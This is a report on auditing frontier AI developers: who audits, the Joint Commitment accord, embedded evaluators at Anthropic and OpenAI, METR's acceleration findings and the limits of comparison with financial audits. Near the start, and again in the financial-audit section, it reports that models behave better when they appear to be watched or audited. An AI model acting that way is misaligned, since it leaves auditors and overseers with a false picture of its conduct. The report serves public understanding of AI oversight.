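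Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because people can't audit work they don't understand. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says tests must also be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

A model's behaviour can mislead even an expert. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. This could be a particular problem for embedded assessors, because if they work through a company's internal tools, the model may treat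 them as staff and behave better than it does with the public. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's ordinary work, when nothing signals that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

The last requirement is a report that other people can read. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, he reserved a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. A report on whether a model can help to make a pathogen has to leave some things out, so Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company which starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her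 objection is harder to answer, because "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company would prefer to keep quiet.

### The Joint Commitment

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording, under which each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

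1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
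3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also has no penalties, although a company that falsely announced an audit could still break laws against deception.

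In the third point, "as intended" means as the company intended. An auditor who found that Northmere's monitors worked exactly as designed would have to give a good report, even if the design let most dangerous behaviour through. The accord therefore covers the second of the three jobs, checking compliance, but doesn't require anyone to judge whether the controls are adequate.

Supporters of the accord value it as a sign that the industry accepts responsibility. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei stressed that the pact was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it "a start", according to Duball. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, described it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*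 as "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The SaferAI study gave seven of twelve companies zero for internal audit, so a promise by six companies to have an internal team and a board committee addresses a real weakness. A company can also set up both without any advance in AI research.

Critics doubt that audits will change much unless the auditors' findings have consequences. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluation needs, among other things, measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders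 about failed checks, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord divides responsibilities, and the companies promise repairs, but the accord contains no measurement standards. The auditors report to the board committee, so people outside the company may never hear of a failed check.

### A date for hiring, but none for finishing

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It also "will aim to"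 hold a meeting of an independent board committee by that date to review its compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which commits the company only to trying to hold the meeting by then.

The seven-part test from the start of the report gives very different results for the hiring and for the audit that should follow it.

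| Part | Hiring an auditor | The audit itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each of the six companies | The auditor |
| What act | Hire an external auditor | Assess whether the controls work as intended |
| Threshold | The company has hired one or it hasn't | None beyond the company's own intentions |
| By when | 31 December 2026 | No date |
| Evidence | Not specified; naming the auditor would do | A report to the board committee |
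| Who checks | Nobody named | The board committee |
| After a breach | Nothing | The company is to fix problems; no penalty |

In January a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name, and a refusal would be informative. But there is room for argument about what counts as keeping the promise. In September the companies promised to "partner with" an "independent external auditor or evaluator", while in December they promised to "hire an external auditor". METR took no payment for its recent assessment of Anthropic, so it is unclear whether using an unpaid evaluator would meet the December deadline. Using a firm that depends on the company for most of its income might meet it more easily, though the signatories surely didn't intend that.

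The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who started immediately might have little to audit against. The board committee's first review is due on the same day as the standards. No auditor is required to have finished by then, so the directors may have only the company's own staff to rely on.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

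In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic paid METR nothing for its autumn assessment, but supplied free use of its models | Unclear |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can | What each assessor's agreed scope allows |
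| Who can redact | Anthropic | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can delay | No right to delay announced | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can veto | Nobody | Nobody; the assessors publish independently |

With an agreed scope, unlike general access, both sides know in advance what the assessor is entitled to see. The disadvantage is that problems often turn up where nobody planned to look. Anthropic's own July search missed its fourth break-in, which came to light only because staff were collecting records for METR.

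Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. No law requires Anthropic to admit METR, so the company could presumably end the arrangement. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if the company cannot veto the report.

Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It gives two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, less access and narrower publishing rights than METR. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a partnership to sell Claude to businesses since December 2025, so a harsh report would hurt Accenture's own sales pitch. A developer's stake in an evaluator can also complicate independence. Anthropic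 invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's main rival.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the first substantial result of this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety framework counts automated AI research among its severe risks, and the company alone has most of the relevant data.

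According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's effort between 12 August and 29 October equalled about two and a half people working full time, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

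Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

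In its public report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

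The public sentence was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and nobody without access to both versions could have corrected that impression. An embedded assessor can do this kind of work well, because comparing a company's public and internal statements doesn't require a theory of acceptable risk.

Readers of METR's report have a similar problem, however. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it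 could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could speed up the whole AI race. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about them. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it.

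The four assessors at OpenAI have had only a few weeks under their agreements. The closest equivalent to an assessment by them is METR and Redwood Research's August report on the Hugging Face break-in.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inside access is of little use to assessors if employees are afraid to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

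The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI said the problem was the way of communicating with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because a company can have a sensible rule about sensitive information and someone can break it while doing safety work in good faith. OpenAI would have the better case if the researchers sent METR material that the company's written rules clearly barred them from sharing, but the researchers would if those rules were vague or colleagues had done the same without punishment. Outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing the rules and the messages.

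Whoever is right, other employees may decide it is safer to say little to an evaluator. SB 53 would not reassure them much, because its whistleblower protections do not cover what employees tell outside evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with METR, announced about five weeks after the dismissals, could help if it makes clear what staff may share. An assessor could also ask the developer for a written promise that nobody will be penalized for answering its questions.

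### The comparison with financial auditing

Under the Joint Commitment, each developer is to have its own "minimum internal standards", and its auditor will check whether its controls work as the developer intended. The developer therefore sets the standards it is audited against, whereas in a financial audit, the company has to follow accounting rules written by an independent board, such as how to record a lease or a loss.

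Financial auditors must also follow rules for their own work. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards and keeps them in line with those of an international board (Umesh, 2026, *FRC updates UK audit and assurance standards*). It can punish auditors who do the work badly. In October 2026 it fined Deloitte £6.05 million over its audits of the transport company Go-Ahead for the financial years 2016 to 2020 (Umesh, 2026, *FRC fines Deloitte £6.05m over Go-Ahead Group audit lapses*). The case shows that experienced auditors with settled rules can still fail, and that a penalty may take years. But no one has defined what counts as a careful AI evaluation, so no regulator could fine an assessor for carelessness.

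A financial auditor usually publishes a short opinion and keeps nearly all of the evidence confidential. Few investors complain, partly because a regulator may later inspect the auditor's working papers. Nobody has that power over the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If a government body with competent staff could read the full version, the public would have less need to see it.

The comparison with financial auditing fails in several ways. Accounts mostly describe past events, and an auditor can check them against bank statements and invoices from outside the company. An AI auditor may have to judge what a skilled, malicious user could do with a model next year, and no third party has a record of that. Unlike a ledger, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being audited. Finally, accountants measure nearly everything in money, but there is no common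 unit for the risk of a cyberattack and the risk of a pandemic.

AI assessment may have an advantage over financial auditing in how it is funded. Companies pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep the client happy, whereas Anthropic paid METR nothing for its assessment. This arrangement is unlikely to last if every large developer needs a full audit each year, because unpaid nonprofits can hardly supply a team that matches a developer's staff role by role.

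In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under government supervision. Rubio-Licht reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed such a body. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk wants rival developers to test one another's models before release. Rivals have the competence and a strong motive to find faults, but developers that redact reports to avoid helping competitors may not want those competitors testing their models. A standards body would help auditors most, because they could then check a company against rules that the company had not written alone.

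### Legal and environmental claims

None of these arrangements covers a developer's compliance with the law in general. METR's work at Anthropic and the accord's four points concern the risks of models, so an assessor could do this work without asking where a company got its training books. The EU's Digital Services Act does require a narrower legal audit. Very large online platforms and search engines, including Google's and Meta's, must pay for an independent audit every year of their compliance with duties such as dealing with illegal content. A US Federal Trade Commission order also requires Meta to have an outsider assess its privacy programme every two years. Neither requirement covers copyright in training data or compliance with SB 53.

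Accounting firms review the yearly environmental figures of companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but they have less access and their checks are less thorough. The auditors that the six companies are due to hire by 31 December will have no reason to check water use unless a company adds it to the contract.
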